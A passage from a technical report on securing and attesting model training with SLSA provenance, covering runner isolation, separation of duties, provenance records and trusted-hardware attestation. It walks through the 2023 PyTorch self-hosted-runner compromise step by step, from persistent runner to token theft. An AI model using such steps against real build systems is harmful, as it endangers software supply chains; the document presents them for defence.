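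The logs and timestamp services may also change during the run. Sigstore's default settings list its own timestamp authority as valid from 4 July 2025. If a 60-day run had begun on 15 June 2025, a verifier that never refreshed its settings after the first day might have rejected the later timestamps. A verifier that kept only the newest settings could reject records from an older log. The company can reduce this risk by storing each checkpoint with its certificate, timestamp and proof of log entry, and with the service keys that were current at signing.

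## Self-hosted runners and separating builder from user inside one organization

Renewed credentials and a separate signing service protect a training run only if the cluster's users cannot control either. A team that builds on GitHub's machines gets this separation because another company runs the platform, but a team that uses self-hosted runners has to create it.

The usual way to add a machine to a hosted build service is to make it a self-hosted runner. The owner installs a small program that connects to the service, waits for jobs and runs them. The machine can be a physical server, a virtual machine or a container, according to GitHub's *Self-hosted runners*. The service still assigns the jobs, but the owner has to maintain and secure the machine.

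Machine-learning projects often need accelerators that the hosted service doesn't offer. According to *Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration* (2025), GitHub's paid plans include machines with Nvidia T4 GPUs, but users cannot specify the hardware. *Linac* (2026), which presents a GPU library for linear algebra, describes a common workaround in which a container registers a machine with a suitable GPU as a temporary runner and removes the registration when it shuts down. A runner inside the company's network can also read private training data without sending it to an outside service, and its jobs can run for up to five days, compared with six hours on the hosted service.

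### Persistent runners and the PyTorch weakness

GitHub deletes each of its own machines after one job. By default, a self-hosted runner takes one job after another on the same machine, so anything a job leaves behind is there for the next. To avoid this, an operator can recreate the runner for each job. *Linac* uses a temporary runner whose container can run several jobs before it shuts down. That is reasonable for testing, but for Level 3 the operator would have to replace the container after every job.

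In 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed how much an intruder can gain from a persistent runner. Their target was PyTorch, and Stawinski published the details in January 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* describes the attack, which went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers corrected a typo in PyTorch's documentation. This made them previous contributors, whose later pull requests ran without anyone's approval.
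2. They opened a pull request containing code that ran on PyTorch's self-hosted runners.
3. The code installed a second runner program, which answered to the researchers and kept running after the job ended.
4. They waited for a later job on the same machine and copied its access token, which could write to the repository.
5. With that token they started another job and extracted longer-lasting credentials, which gave access to more than 93 repositories.

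They also obtained keys for uploading PyTorch releases, so an attacker could have replaced the framework that many companies use for training. The researchers reported the weakness to Meta in August 2023. Two months later Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated, and it eventually paid them $5,000.

The first two steps break no Level 3 rule, because SLSA expects untrusted tenants to run any code they like. PyTorch's runners lacked the Level 3 guarantee that no build can persist into the environment of a later one. If PyTorch had recreated its runners for each job, the second runner program would have disappeared with the first job, and the researchers could not have waited for someone else's token. Once they had stolen the token, however, a fresh machine did not stop them from using it to choose the code for the job in step 5, which ran on one of GitHub's own fresh machines.

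The same weakness could affect a training cluster. A small experiment could leave a program on a machine, and that program could copy the 60-day run's storage credentials once the run starts there.

According to DevClass, GitHub advises using self-hosted runners only with private repositories, since anyone can propose changes to a public one. The energy company Equinor, in its internal guidance *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*, prefers machines that do not persist and asks each team for a threat model that the people responsible for the risk accept. Edgeless Systems avoids the risk of self-hosting by building its Constellation software only on GitHub's machines, but a team training a large model doesn't have that option.

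### Which machines have to meet the requirements

SLSA does not ban self-hosted runners at any level. Its requirements apply to every system "responsible for informing the provenance", including the systems those depend on. SLSA distinguishes three cases, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Who produces the provenance | What must meet the requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, which calls a runner only for individual items | The platform | A build service packages a library and sends one test to a GPU machine |
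| The runner | The runner | A training machine writes and signs its own record, and the build service only starts the job |
| Both, or the runner with credentials from the platform | Both | A training machine reports its settings, and the build service adds the commit and signs |

GitHub's artifact attestations fall into the last case if the job uses a self-hosted runner, because the job signs them on that runner with a token from GitHub. If the runner is insecure, the attestations can't be trusted, even if GitHub's service is secure.

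The exemption for the runner in the first case is harder to interpret. The phrase "individual items" suggests that it covers only a runner that does a separate task for a build that runs elsewhere. Read literally, it would also cover a runner that carries out the entire build, provided that the platform writes the provenance from its own data. But Level 3 also requires isolation wherever the build steps run, and on a persistent runner, one build could alter the next one's output while the platform's record remained accurate.

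Operators have found the isolation rules hard to apply to their own machines. A GitLab issue from 2024 examines these rules clause by clause because customers wanted to know which runner configurations would reach Level 3. SignPath bases its Level 3 guarantees on machines hosted by Microsoft or GitHub. Whoever signs the provenance for a self-managed build system has to confirm that the system is configured correctly.

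### Training submitted from a hosted job

Level 3 explicitly allows a build to call a remote execution service or a self-hosted runner outside the platform's trust boundary. A company could therefore obtain Level 3 provenance for a model without applying any Level 3 protection to the training.

Suppose the company starts the 60-day run from a hosted build service. On day 1, a five-minute job reads the approved commit and sends a training request to the company's private cluster. On day 60, a second hosted job fetches the finished weights from the cluster and releases them as its output. The service signs provenance for the second job, and every field in that provenance is true.

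| Question about the model | What the hosted job's provenance establishes |
|---|---|
| Which commit defined the release job? | The approved one |
| Where did the release job run? | On a fresh, isolated machine |
| Which machines trained the model? | Nothing |
| Did staff lower the learning rate on day 12? | Nothing |
| Did anyone replace the weights before day 60? | Nothing |

The second job may not have handled the weights at all. SLSA lets a tenant supply the output's digest, so the cluster could send the job only the digest, and the service would sign that. An intruder on the cluster could then substitute other weights without forging anything. Under SLSA, this substitution does not count as unwanted outside influence, because the build itself requested a file from the cluster.

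A verifier can often recognize this arrangement from the platform's limits. GitHub limits jobs on its own machines to six hours, so a job with one GPU gets at most six accelerator-hours. The 60-day run needs 2.88 million. If provenance lists such a machine as the place where a large model was built, it can only describe a packaging step.

The verifier should read the build definition when it first sets its expectations for the model, to check where training runs. If training runs on a separate cluster, the verifier needs a second provenance record, issued by the cluster's control plane, that lists the same digest for the weights as the first. The cluster also needs its own row in the verifier's table of trusted builders, with its own key and level. If the cluster has issued no provenance, the training is at Level 0, even though the release job is at Level 3.

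The hosted job can still provide evidence. If the cluster accepts requests only from that job and lists the job's number and commit among its own external parameters, a verifier can match the two records to confirm that the cluster received the approved request. The cluster's own Build level indicates how far to trust its record of what happened next.

### Tenant and platform in the same company

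The cluster that produces that second record often belongs to the company training the model. SLSA permits this, because one organization can fill several roles and a build platform can serve a single project. SLSA describes use within one organization as the easiest case, because nobody has to trust another organization.

The tenant must still have no control over the control plane. If every researcher has administrator rights on the scheduler, the company cannot excuse the weakness by saying that Level 3 does not cover malicious administrators. Those researchers are also tenants, and Level 3 requires provenance that tenants cannot forge.

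For the 60-day run, researchers could write the training code and request the run, while an infrastructure team operates the scheduler and storage. A few people outside both teams could control the signing service. An engineer who does both research and administration would use two accounts, and her administrator account could not start training jobs. An intruder who stole the password to her research account would then gain only a tenant's permissions.

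Separate accounts don't stop the engineer, since she can log into both. To stop her, the company needs a second administrator to approve any change to the control plane and any login to a machine in the run. It also needs a log of administrators' actions that they cannot edit, and someone other than those administrators to read it. SLSA's assessment questions cover these controls and the approximate number of employees with privileged access. That number matters because two-person approval provides less protection if hundreds of people can approve.

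According to *The Chromium Chronicle #23* (Mukherjee, 2021), no single person should be able to compromise a build on the platform behind Google's Chrome browser without detection. A company can test its own cluster against this standard by asking what each administrator could change alone. Separating departments on an organization chart would not be enough if one shared password opened every system.

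A laboratory with five engineers may not have enough people for three teams. It could still require a second person to approve access to the signing service, or pay an outside company to run it.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

The internal Google system from which SLSA grew applies several of these controls together. Borg is the scheduler that runs jobs on Google's clusters, and Binary Authorization for Borg decides which jobs may start. When Google (2019) first published an account of the system, it defined insider risk to include an outsider who has stolen an employee's credentials. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process:

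1. An engineer changes the code, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves the change.
2. A locked-down build system, separate from the employees who use it, builds the program and signs provenance that lists the sources, dependencies and build parameters.
3. An employee or an automated service submits the program and its settings to Borg. The job will run under a service identity, which determines what data it can reach.
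4. Borg's central controller checks the job against the policy for that identity. By default, both the code and the settings must have gone through review.
5. If the job passes, the controller issues its credentials and starts it. If it fails, Borg refuses to run it, even when the person who submitted it is otherwise allowed to deploy jobs.

Policy changes also require review, so an engineer acting alone cannot weaken the rule and then deploy the program. After a job starts, another check runs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any job that no longer satisfies its policy.

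In an emergency, a developer can bypass the check in step 4 by giving a reason. The system then logs the details, including a reference to a snapshot of the code, and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the identity. This would suit urgent repairs to a training run, because engineers could act immediately without bypassing the check in secret.

On a training cluster, the scheduler could use such a check to refuse an unreviewed data mixture on day 1, whereas a SLSA verifier could reject the weights only after the company had paid for the 60-day run. If staff restarted the run on day 12 with a lower learning rate, a second engineer would have to approve the new value. The daily check would examine the run about 60 times, but it compares jobs with policies, so it would probably not detect an intruder's changes to the program in memory.

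Google acknowledges that human review before deployment is poorly suited to "iterative development of machine learning code" and says it uses alternative controls there. It does not describe those controls, which is an important gap for machine learning. Development jobs without access to sensitive data can also run with fewer controls, because the system mainly exists to protect user data. A company that wanted to protect its weights could treat the final training run as a production service, with full review, and run small experiments under looser rules.

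### How much a company's own record proves

An outsider could object that the company still vouches for itself. It writes the training code, runs the cluster, holds the signing key and chooses the second approver. If its managers wanted a false record, their staff could produce one with a valid signature and all the required approvals.

The objection is correct about a dishonest company, and SLSA's stated goals do not include protecting against one. This matters more for models than for most software, because a customer or regulator may want the provenance to check what the company has said about its training data, which gives the company a motive to falsify the provenance.

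The company also needs the record, because it is the first victim if a researcher poisons the data mixture or an intruder uses a stolen password to swap a checkpoint. Separation of duties helps the company detect both. It also makes deliberate deception by the company riskier, because several people have to cooperate and any of them could report it. That may deter some managers, but it gives an outsider no direct evidence that a particular record is true.

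An outside auditor who certifies a platform can provide some of that evidence by examining records that the company keeps private. For a training cluster, the auditor could list everyone with administrator rights, test whether a researcher's account can reach the signing key, and compare a sample of administrator logins with the approvals for them.

SLSA recommends regular recertification, but its specification sets no interval. In its example, a small software team has yearly penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system. The 60-day run could start and finish between two tests, and an administrator could gain and lose extra permissions in that time. For a model this expensive, the auditor should also visit during the run, or afterwards review a complete log of permission changes that the company's administrators could not edit.

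## Writing a training run as SLSA provenance

An auditor can examine the cluster itself, but most verifiers will see only the provenance it issues. SLSA's recommended provenance format, provenance v1, contains nothing specific to compiling code, so a training team can use it unchanged. The team still has to decide what to put in each field, and those decisions affect how much a verifier can check.

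A SLSA provenance record is a JSON document, a text file of named fields that both people and programs can read. Its outer layer comes from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about the steps of a supply chain. This layer contains the subject, which lists the artifacts the statement describes, and the predicate, which is the claim about them. SLSA defines the predicate, which has one part for the build's inputs and another for the details of a particular execution.

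### The fields

| Field | Small library | 60-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Name and digest of the package | Name and digest of the weights or checkpoint |
| Build type | A GitHub Actions workflow | Training from a settings file in a repository |
| External parameters | Repository and version tag | Repository, tag and path of the settings file; checkpoint to resume from |
| Internal parameters | Type of processor | Type of accelerator and list of machines |
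| Resolved dependencies | Exact commit and downloaded packages | Exact commit, container image, dataset and starting checkpoint |
| Builder identity | GitHub's hosted machines | The company's cluster in its normal mode |
| Invocation identifier | Number of the workflow run | Number of the run segment |
| Start and finish times | Five minutes apart | About 35 hours apart for a segment, 60 days for the whole run |
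| Byproducts | Build log | Training log and the complete settings |

The only fields SLSA requires in the predicate are the build type, the external parameters and the builder identity. A record that left out the dataset, the machines and the dates would still follow the format.

A value is an external parameter if the user chose it and an internal parameter if the platform did. GitLab's *Class*, a reference page for the company's source code, shows that GitLab's provenance lists the processor architecture, the job number and the runner's name as internal parameters, because the platform sets them. If a researcher asks for 250 machines and the scheduler picks which ones to use, the number is an external parameter and the machines' names are internal parameters.

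The builder identity must refer to a particular installation. In SLSA's example, one instance of Tekton can be a build platform but Tekton itself cannot, so "Slurm" would not identify a training cluster. The identifier should lead to a page that gives the claimed build level, explains how complete each field is, and lists any fields that the tenant fills in without checks. A verifier needs that page to tell whether the dataset entry came from the control plane or from the job.

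The invocation identifier should be globally unique, but Slurm keeps a job's number when it requeues an interrupted job, so several run segments could share one number. The control plane can add the segment's number to the identifier to tell them apart.

Byproducts are files other than the output that may help an investigation. SLSA recommends listing only the intermediate files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. Checkpoints meet both conditions, so a record that covers the whole run can list them as byproducts. However, someone verifying the finished weights would have no reason to check them.

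Teams can also add their own fields. A verifier must ignore added fields that it doesn't recognize, except among the external parameters, where it should reject them. SLSA therefore advises designing added fields so that ignoring one never turns a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose a laboratory adds the field "examplelab_shellOpened" to mark runs that someone logged into. A verifier that doesn't recognize the field would ignore it and accept a run that the laboratory wanted rejected. It would be safer to mark the runs that nobody logged into, with a field called "examplelab_noShellOpened", because a verifier that ignores this field only misses a reason to accept the run.

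### Choosing a build type for training

The build type identifies the template that gives the parameters their meaning. It should link to a document that describes the process, defines the parameters, explains how to start a build from the record, and includes a complete example. A build type for GitHub workflows would describe only the job that submitted the training run, so a team needs a build type written for training itself.

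The easiest build type to implement would record the launch command with all its settings. If the command had 200 settings, the 41 segments of the 60-day run would produce 8,200 values, and a verifier would need an expected value for each. This is why SLSA warns about lists of commands. A build type based on a reviewed settings file needs only four parameters per segment: the repository, the tag, the file's path and the starting checkpoint. That makes 164 values, most of which repeat from one segment to the next. The build type's document can state anything that never changes, such as the launch program's name, so the records don't have to repeat it.

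Launch programs often make this design hard to implement. Many combine a settings file with default values and command-line changes on the engineer's own computer, then send the cluster only the result, so the control plane cannot determine which values came from the repository. SLSA recommends changing the platform to read the settings directly from version control. The alternative is to treat the combining step as a separate build with its own provenance, but that build is hard to secure because it usually runs on an untrusted workstation. In either case, the byproducts can include a digest of the combined settings, which would help someone investigating an unexpected value.

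SLSA also suggests that the platform take the build definition, the part of the provenance that covers the inputs, as its only top-level input. The scheduler would then start each segment from the same text that later appears in the signed provenance, so any extra setting an engineer passed to the job at launch would appear there too.

### The whole run as one record

The example below uses invented values, with short names in place of web addresses and digests of only four characters. It assumes that each segment completes 10,000 training steps and that staff make their three changes to the settings during the interruptions after segments 8, 20 and 32, on days 12, 30 and 47.

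```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "final-weights", "digest": {"sha256": "f7d2"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "train-whole-run-v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "model-settings",
        "file": "run60.yaml",
        "tagFromStep": {
          "0": "r1", "80000": "r2",
          "200000": "r3", "320000": "r4"
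        }
      },
      "internalParameters": {"accelerator": "type-x"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "settings-r1", "digest": {"gitCommit": "4be1"}},
        {"name": "settings-r2", "digest": {"gitCommit": "9d27"}},
        {"name": "settings-r3", "digest": {"gitCommit": "a6f3"}},
        {"name": "settings-r4", "digest": {"gitCommit": "38ce"}},
        {"name": "container-image", "digest": {"sha256": "70b9"}},
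        {"name": "dataset-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "52ab"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "company-cluster-normal"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run60",
        "startedOn": "2026-03-01T00:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-04-30T00:00:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "training-log", "digest": {"sha256": "c402"}}
      ]
    }
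  }
}
```

Staff supplied the tags r1 to r4, so the tags are external parameters. The commits they pointed to are dependencies. SLSA uses the same division in its example, where the parameter is a branch called "main" and the dependency is the exact commit on that branch when the build ran. The distinction matters because someone can move a branch or tag later, but the digest still identifies the original version.

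This record is accurate, but it fits the format awkwardly. According to SLSA, the build definition should contain everything needed to initialize the build and begin execution. Tags r2, r3 and r4 did not exist when the 60-day run began, so nobody could have started the run from this definition. The resolved dependencies are an unordered collection, so only the "tagFromStep" parameter shows when each revision applied. The record also omits the run's 40 restarts.

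### The same run as a chain

If each run segment counts as a separate build, the first start and the 40 restarts produce 41 records. The example below is the record for segment 9, which begins after staff lower the learning rate on day 12. It omits the optional internal parameters and byproducts.

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "checkpoint-90000", "digest": {"sha256": "e26b"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance-v1",
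  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "train-segment-v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "model-settings",
        "ref": "r2",
        "file": "run60.yaml",
        "resumeFrom": "checkpoint-80000"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "settings-r2", "digest": {"gitCommit": "9d27"}},
        {"name": "checkpoint-80000", "digest": {"sha256": "c81f"}},
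        {"name": "container-image", "digest": {"sha256": "70b9"}},
        {"name": "dataset-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "52ab"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "company-cluster-normal"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run60-segment9",
        "startedOn": "2026-03-12T17:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-03-14T04:00:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The digest c81f links this record to the one before it, because segment 8 lists the same digest as its output. The table shows five of the 41 records.

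| Record | Starting checkpoint | Settings revision | Last checkpoint produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the program creates random weights | 4be1 | 1d05 |
| 2 | 1d05 | 4be1 | 6f38 |
| 8 | a90c | 4be1 | c81f |
| 9 | c81f | 9d27 | e26b |
| 41 | 77f0 | 38ce | f7d2 |

Changing settings no longer requires a special parameter. Records 1 to 8 list revision 4be1, records 9 to 20 list 9d27, records 21 to 32 list a6f3, and the last nine list 38ce. Each build definition contains only values that existed when its segment began.

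The example lists only the last checkpoint as its subject. A real record should list every checkpoint (about 35 if the run saves one an hour) so that a verifier can follow a rollback.

### A level for each record

Each of the 41 records has its own build level. Suppose segment 17 ran in the cluster's less secure debugging mode, which a verifier trusts only to Level 2, and the other segments ran in the normal mode at Level 3. The final weights are still at Level 3 because levels are not transitive, even though tampering in segment 17 could have affected every later checkpoint.

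A verification summary can report the levels of earlier records. Its optional "dependencyLevels" field counts the direct and indirect dependencies at each level. In the example, the final weights depend on 40 earlier checkpoints. If the container image was at Level 3 and the dataset had no provenance, the summary would include the following, ignoring whatever went into the image and dataset:

```json
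{
  "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3"],
  "dependencyLevels": {
    "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3": 40,
    "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2": 1,
    "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_0": 1
  }
}
```

The counts don't identify the weak dependencies. The summary would be the same if the dataset were at Level 2 and segment 17 had no provenance, which would be a more serious gap in the chain. A consumer who sees any count below Level 3 should ask the verifier which dependency it refers to. If the field is missing, the verifier has made no claim about the dependencies.

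### A dataset of many files

A dataset can have far too many files to list in each record. The list of files and digests suggested earlier can go in a separate text file, called a manifest:

```text
0b6e  web/part-00001
e91c  web/part-00002
47d8  code/part-00001
```

If the dataset is 100 terabytes in one-gigabyte files, the manifest has 100,000 lines and takes up 10 megabytes, at about 100 bytes per line with full-length digests. The provenance needs only the digest of the manifest, 52ab in the example. The team should sort the lines so that the same files always produce the same manifest. The documentation for in-toto's Go library on pkg.go.dev also lists ready-made digest types for directories and Git trees.

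SLSA advises recording the digest of anything a parameter refers to in the resolved dependencies, but a Level 3 record may leave dependencies out. The team can avoid relying on that field by writing the manifest's digest into the settings file. Anyone who checks the revision of that file then also checks the choice of dataset, and the training program can read the expected digest from the same file. If the launch request itself contains the digest, the digest is an input value and belongs among the external parameters.

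The manifest must describe the files that the training program reads. Teams often store data compressed, and unpacking a file changes its digest. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for tracing digital content, lets the record of an uncompressed file list the compressed one as an "ingredient". In SLSA, unpacking is a build, with the compressed file as its dependency and the unpacked file as its output. Splitting the text into tokens is also a build.

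### Order and random seeds

The manifest identifies the data but not the order in which the program reads it, and a different order produces different weights. Programs usually shuffle the data using a seed, a starting number that determines all their random choices, so the same seed, code and files give the same order.

If a run restarts, the manifest, settings and seed may not be enough to determine which documents it trained on. Suppose a dataset has four documents, A to D, and the seed puts them in the order C, A, D, B. The run stops after two documents. If the checkpoint includes the program's position in the data, the next segment trains on D and B. If it doesn't, the program trains on C and A again. The provenance would list the same manifest, settings and seed in both cases.

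Saving the position in the checkpoint solves the problem, because the checkpoint's digest then covers it. The number of machines may matter too. If each machine reads its own share of the data, restarting on 240 machines instead of 250 divides the data differently. A record meant for reconstructing the data order should therefore include the number of machines.

The seed belongs in the settings file. If the program takes its seed from the computer's clock instead, the record can still meet Level 3, because no outsider has influenced the build, but nobody can reconstruct the order from the record. A company that wants to keep such settings private could publish only their hash, as *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes for seeds and other training settings. Hashing them together with a secret random value would be safer, because anyone could find a seed hashed on its own by hashing likely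 numbers until one matched.

### A model in hundreds of shards

Large models are also too big to store conveniently in one file. If each of the 250 machines saves its own part, or shard, 500 gigabytes of weights become 250 files of two gigabytes each. The subject field can list many artifacts, so the team could list all the shards.

Listing every checkpoint shard separately in the record would leave a gap, because in-toto matches artifacts purely by digest. If the record of segment 41 lists 35 checkpoints of 250 shards each, it contains 8,750 digests. An attacker could replace half the shards of the final checkpoint with the corresponding shards from one saved 30 hours earlier. Every file would still match a digest in the record, so a verifier that checked them one by one would accept a model that training never produced.

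A manifest of shards prevents this. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a signed manifest that lists every file in the model with its digest. It also suggests computing a root hash, a single digest for the whole list, which other documents such as SLSA provenance can use to refer to the model. Each checkpoint then needs only one entry in the subject field. The mixed model fails verification because its root hash differs from that of every genuine checkpoint.

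The machines can compute the digests of the shards in parallel. A user who needs only some of the files can check those against the list without downloading the rest. CoSAI suggests separate digests for portions of very large files. But the same files will produce different root hashes unless everyone writes the list in the same standard form.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for signing models. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the model-signing software puts the manifest in an in-toto statement and can compute digests of whole or divided files. In September 2025 CoSAI described support for signed provenance as a goal for future releases. A signature in this format therefore showed who had signed the model and that it had not changed since, but not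 how it was trained.

Companies often convert a model before release, for example by merging its shards or storing each weight in fewer bits. The converted files have new digests, which don't match those in the record of segment 41. The conversion therefore needs its own provenance, a 42nd record that lists the final checkpoint as a dependency.

### What a verifier would compare

To verify the final weights of the 60-day run, a verifier starts with record 41 and works backwards. Its expectations could be as follows.

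| Item | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Root hash of the downloaded weights | The one in the subject of record 41 |
| Signing key and builder identity | The cluster's normal mode, trusted to Level 3 |
| Build type | "train-segment-v1" |
| Repository and settings file | "model-settings" and "run60.yaml" in every record |
| Tag | One that the repository protects against later changes |
| Starting checkpoint | None in record 1; in every other record, a checkpoint from an earlier accepted record |
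| Dataset manifest | 52ab, or another digest that the producer has announced |

Starting checkpoints follow the rule suggested earlier for rollbacks, so the verifier doesn't need to know in advance which checkpoint each segment started from. The process ends at record 1. Only the final weights have to be available, because the verifier can compare the earlier checkpoints' digests from one record to the next.

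Level 3 alone does not let a verifier confirm that each segment started from the checkpoint the previous segment saved, because the starting checkpoint's digest is among the resolved dependencies, and Level 3 does not require that list to be complete. A record could include the name "checkpoint-80000" in its external parameters but omit the digest c81f, and the verifier could not tell whether segment 9 had loaded the file that segment 8 saved. The build type's documentation should therefore require digests for the starting checkpoint and the dataset manifest. The builder's page should also state that the control plane computes these digests, and a verifier should reject any segment record that lacks them.

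These checks don't reveal the settings themselves. A verifier who wants to know the learning rate has to open revision 9d27 of the settings file, which a company may be unwilling to publish.

### Data used, test results and other claims

Even a complete list of dependencies shows only what data was available to the training program. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which can establish which datasets were eligible, from a separate proof that can establish which batches and updates the training used. The paper proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. It also discusses protocols that certify statistical properties of a dataset without revealing individual examples. Without proof of which batches were used, consumers have only the training job's own record,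 which can go in the kind of second attestation described earlier.

Test results don't belong in provenance either, because they come from evaluating the finished model and not from building it. CoSAI separates claims about how a producer made a model from claims about its properties, such as its score on a benchmark. An evaluator can make the second kind of claim in another in-toto statement about the same weights. In this invented example, the predicate identifies the test set and the evaluation code as well as the score:

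```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "final-weights", "digest": {"sha256": "f7d2"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "evaluation-result-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "testSet": {"sha256": "8e51"},
    "evaluationCode": {"gitCommit": "b3c7"},
    "score": "71.4"
  }
}
```

Without those two digests, nobody could tell whether two scores came from the same test. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla similarly use a signed record to tie a measurement to the digests of its inputs, the policy it served and the model's intended deployment context. Only a signer the policy authorizes for that measurement can issue the record. The evaluator should sign with its own key, since the training cluster did not observe the test. A signature doesn't make the score correct, but CoSAI points out that consumers can stop trusting a signer found to have made a false claim.

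A bill of materials, which is an inventory of what a product contains, can record other details that SLSA provenance does not require, such as the version and licence of each dependency. People use it mainly to find known vulnerabilities and check licences. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes two formats, CycloneDX ML-BOM and the SPDX AI profile, that extend such inventories to models, datasets and training configurations. For the 60-day run, an inventory could give the licence and origin of each source in the data mixture, and the provenance would identify the exact files.

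Inventories also vary in reliability. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and records where the evidence is. That would help a reader distinguish a licence that a data engineer typed in from one that software deduced from the files. The inventory is itself an artifact, so the provenance format can cover it too. If the control plane generates the inventory in a separate build, a Level 3 record can show which program produced it and from which manifest, although the licences in it may still be wrong.

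## Systems that have attested to model training

*SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept in the sigstore/model-transparency repository, trains a small model on CIFAR10, a standard dataset of 60,000 tiny images, and generates SLSA provenance for it. It runs on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud and can save the model in any of six TensorFlow and PyTorch formats. The project deferred support for training that needs accelerators or takes several hours.

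Its documentation suggests that a company can use the records to look up which models it trained with a vulnerable version of a training framework, then decide whether to retrain them. This works only if the provenance lists the framework among its dependencies, which no build level requires.

*SLSA for Models on Google Cloud Platform* gives the steps for the cloud version. The user creates a small Kubernetes cluster of machines with four virtual processors each and no GPUs, then installs Tekton and Tekton Chains. A pipeline fetches the code, trains the model and uploads it. Chains then signs the provenance and records the signature in Sigstore's public log.

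This setup has the main parts of Build Level 2, because Chains writes the record outside the training steps and anyone with the public key can check the signature. However, the user creates the signing key, stores it in the cluster and administers the cluster. If the same user also starts the training, she is a tenant with full control over the control plane and can sign any record. To claim Level 2 with any confidence, a company would have to have someone else administer the cluster. Level 3 would also require isolation between builds. The guide's last step checks the signature and the file's digest but not the parameters, so it would accept a model that the same cluster had trained from an attacker's copy of the code.

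### Trusted hardware around the pipeline

SLSA's Level 3 does not cover a malicious platform administrator. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, address that threat for companies that rent machines from an outside training service. Their system, developed at Intel, runs the training pipeline inside Intel TDX, a processor feature that shields a virtual machine from whoever operates the physical one. It works as follows:

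1. A client program beside the pipeline computes the digest of each input and has a verification service check it.
2. While the pipeline runs, the client records changes to the weights and settings.
3. When the operation ends, the client signs a record of the inputs, the output and the state of the machine, using a key that the trusted hardware generated.
4. The record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, and the client stores it in an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor log.

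The fourth step produces the kind of chain a verifier of the 60-day run would need, one that extends back to data preparation. The records use C2PA's format, so a tool built for SLSA provenance could not read them without conversion.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further for a narrower task. They used a version of the language model BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The reranker variants were built on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B, which have roughly two billion parameters each. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, and most of the added time went to writing the records. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half.

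The paper calls these measurements preliminary and does not give a table of results, the length of any run or the size of the BERT model. An 8% overhead on the 60-day run would add 230,400 accelerator-hours, but the tests are a poor guide to a run of that size. The 60-day run would need attestation on GPUs and across several machines, but the prototype could not attest to what happened on a GPU, and Spoczynski and colleagues left training across several machines for future work.

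Atlas meets the requirement for authentic provenance and goes beyond Level 3 by recording every input and guarding against the operator. However, it may not prevent tenants from forging the record. The client connects to the training software through PyTorch hooks and Keras callbacks, which run inside the training program. In SLSA's terms, that program belongs to the tenant, so a compromised one might report a false learning rate for the client to sign. Atlas isolates the pipeline while it runs but does not explicitly require a fresh environment for each build.

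A later system, PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), extends the protection to the GPU by combining Intel TDX with Nvidia's H100, which can attest to its own configuration. It covers pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) and fine-tuning, and the paper reports less than 11% overhead for common operations.

The system can also record what a program reads from a dataset too large for protected memory. Such a dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could change it at any time, so the system hashes each document as the program loads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. In a simplified version, if three documents had the hashes 17, 42 and 58, the hashes would add up to 117 in any order. The real method uses far larger numbers, which make it impractical to find other documents with the same total.

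This is stronger evidence than a dataset manifest in SLSA provenance, which lists the data that was available rather than the data the program loaded. But because the total doesn't depend on order, a team would also need to record the seed and the position in the data to reconstruct the run.

### Replaying a sample of the work

Putting trusted hardware on every machine is expensive, so some systems recompute part of the training to check it instead. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a company that fine-tunes models for clients sends each client digests of the training state at set points and stores the states themselves. The client later picks segments of the run, and a processor with trusted hardware recomputes them. The accelerators that did the original training need no special protection. This resembles the single-segment reruns described earlier, except that the client can have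 the training checked without seeing the model's weights.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system with much finer checks, which creates a record for every weight update. Each record contains a hash of the data used and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. To make a fingerprint, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed random matrix, which gives a much smaller result, and then hashes that result. If an intruder alters the weights between two updates, the "after" fingerprint of one record should no longer match the "before" fingerprint of the next. The intruder therefore has to hide the change inside an update, and the system replays some updates at random to catch this.

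The protection depends on how many updates she falsifies. If the system replays each update with probability p, the chance that it catches at least one of k false updates is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table uses p = 0.01.

| False updates | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

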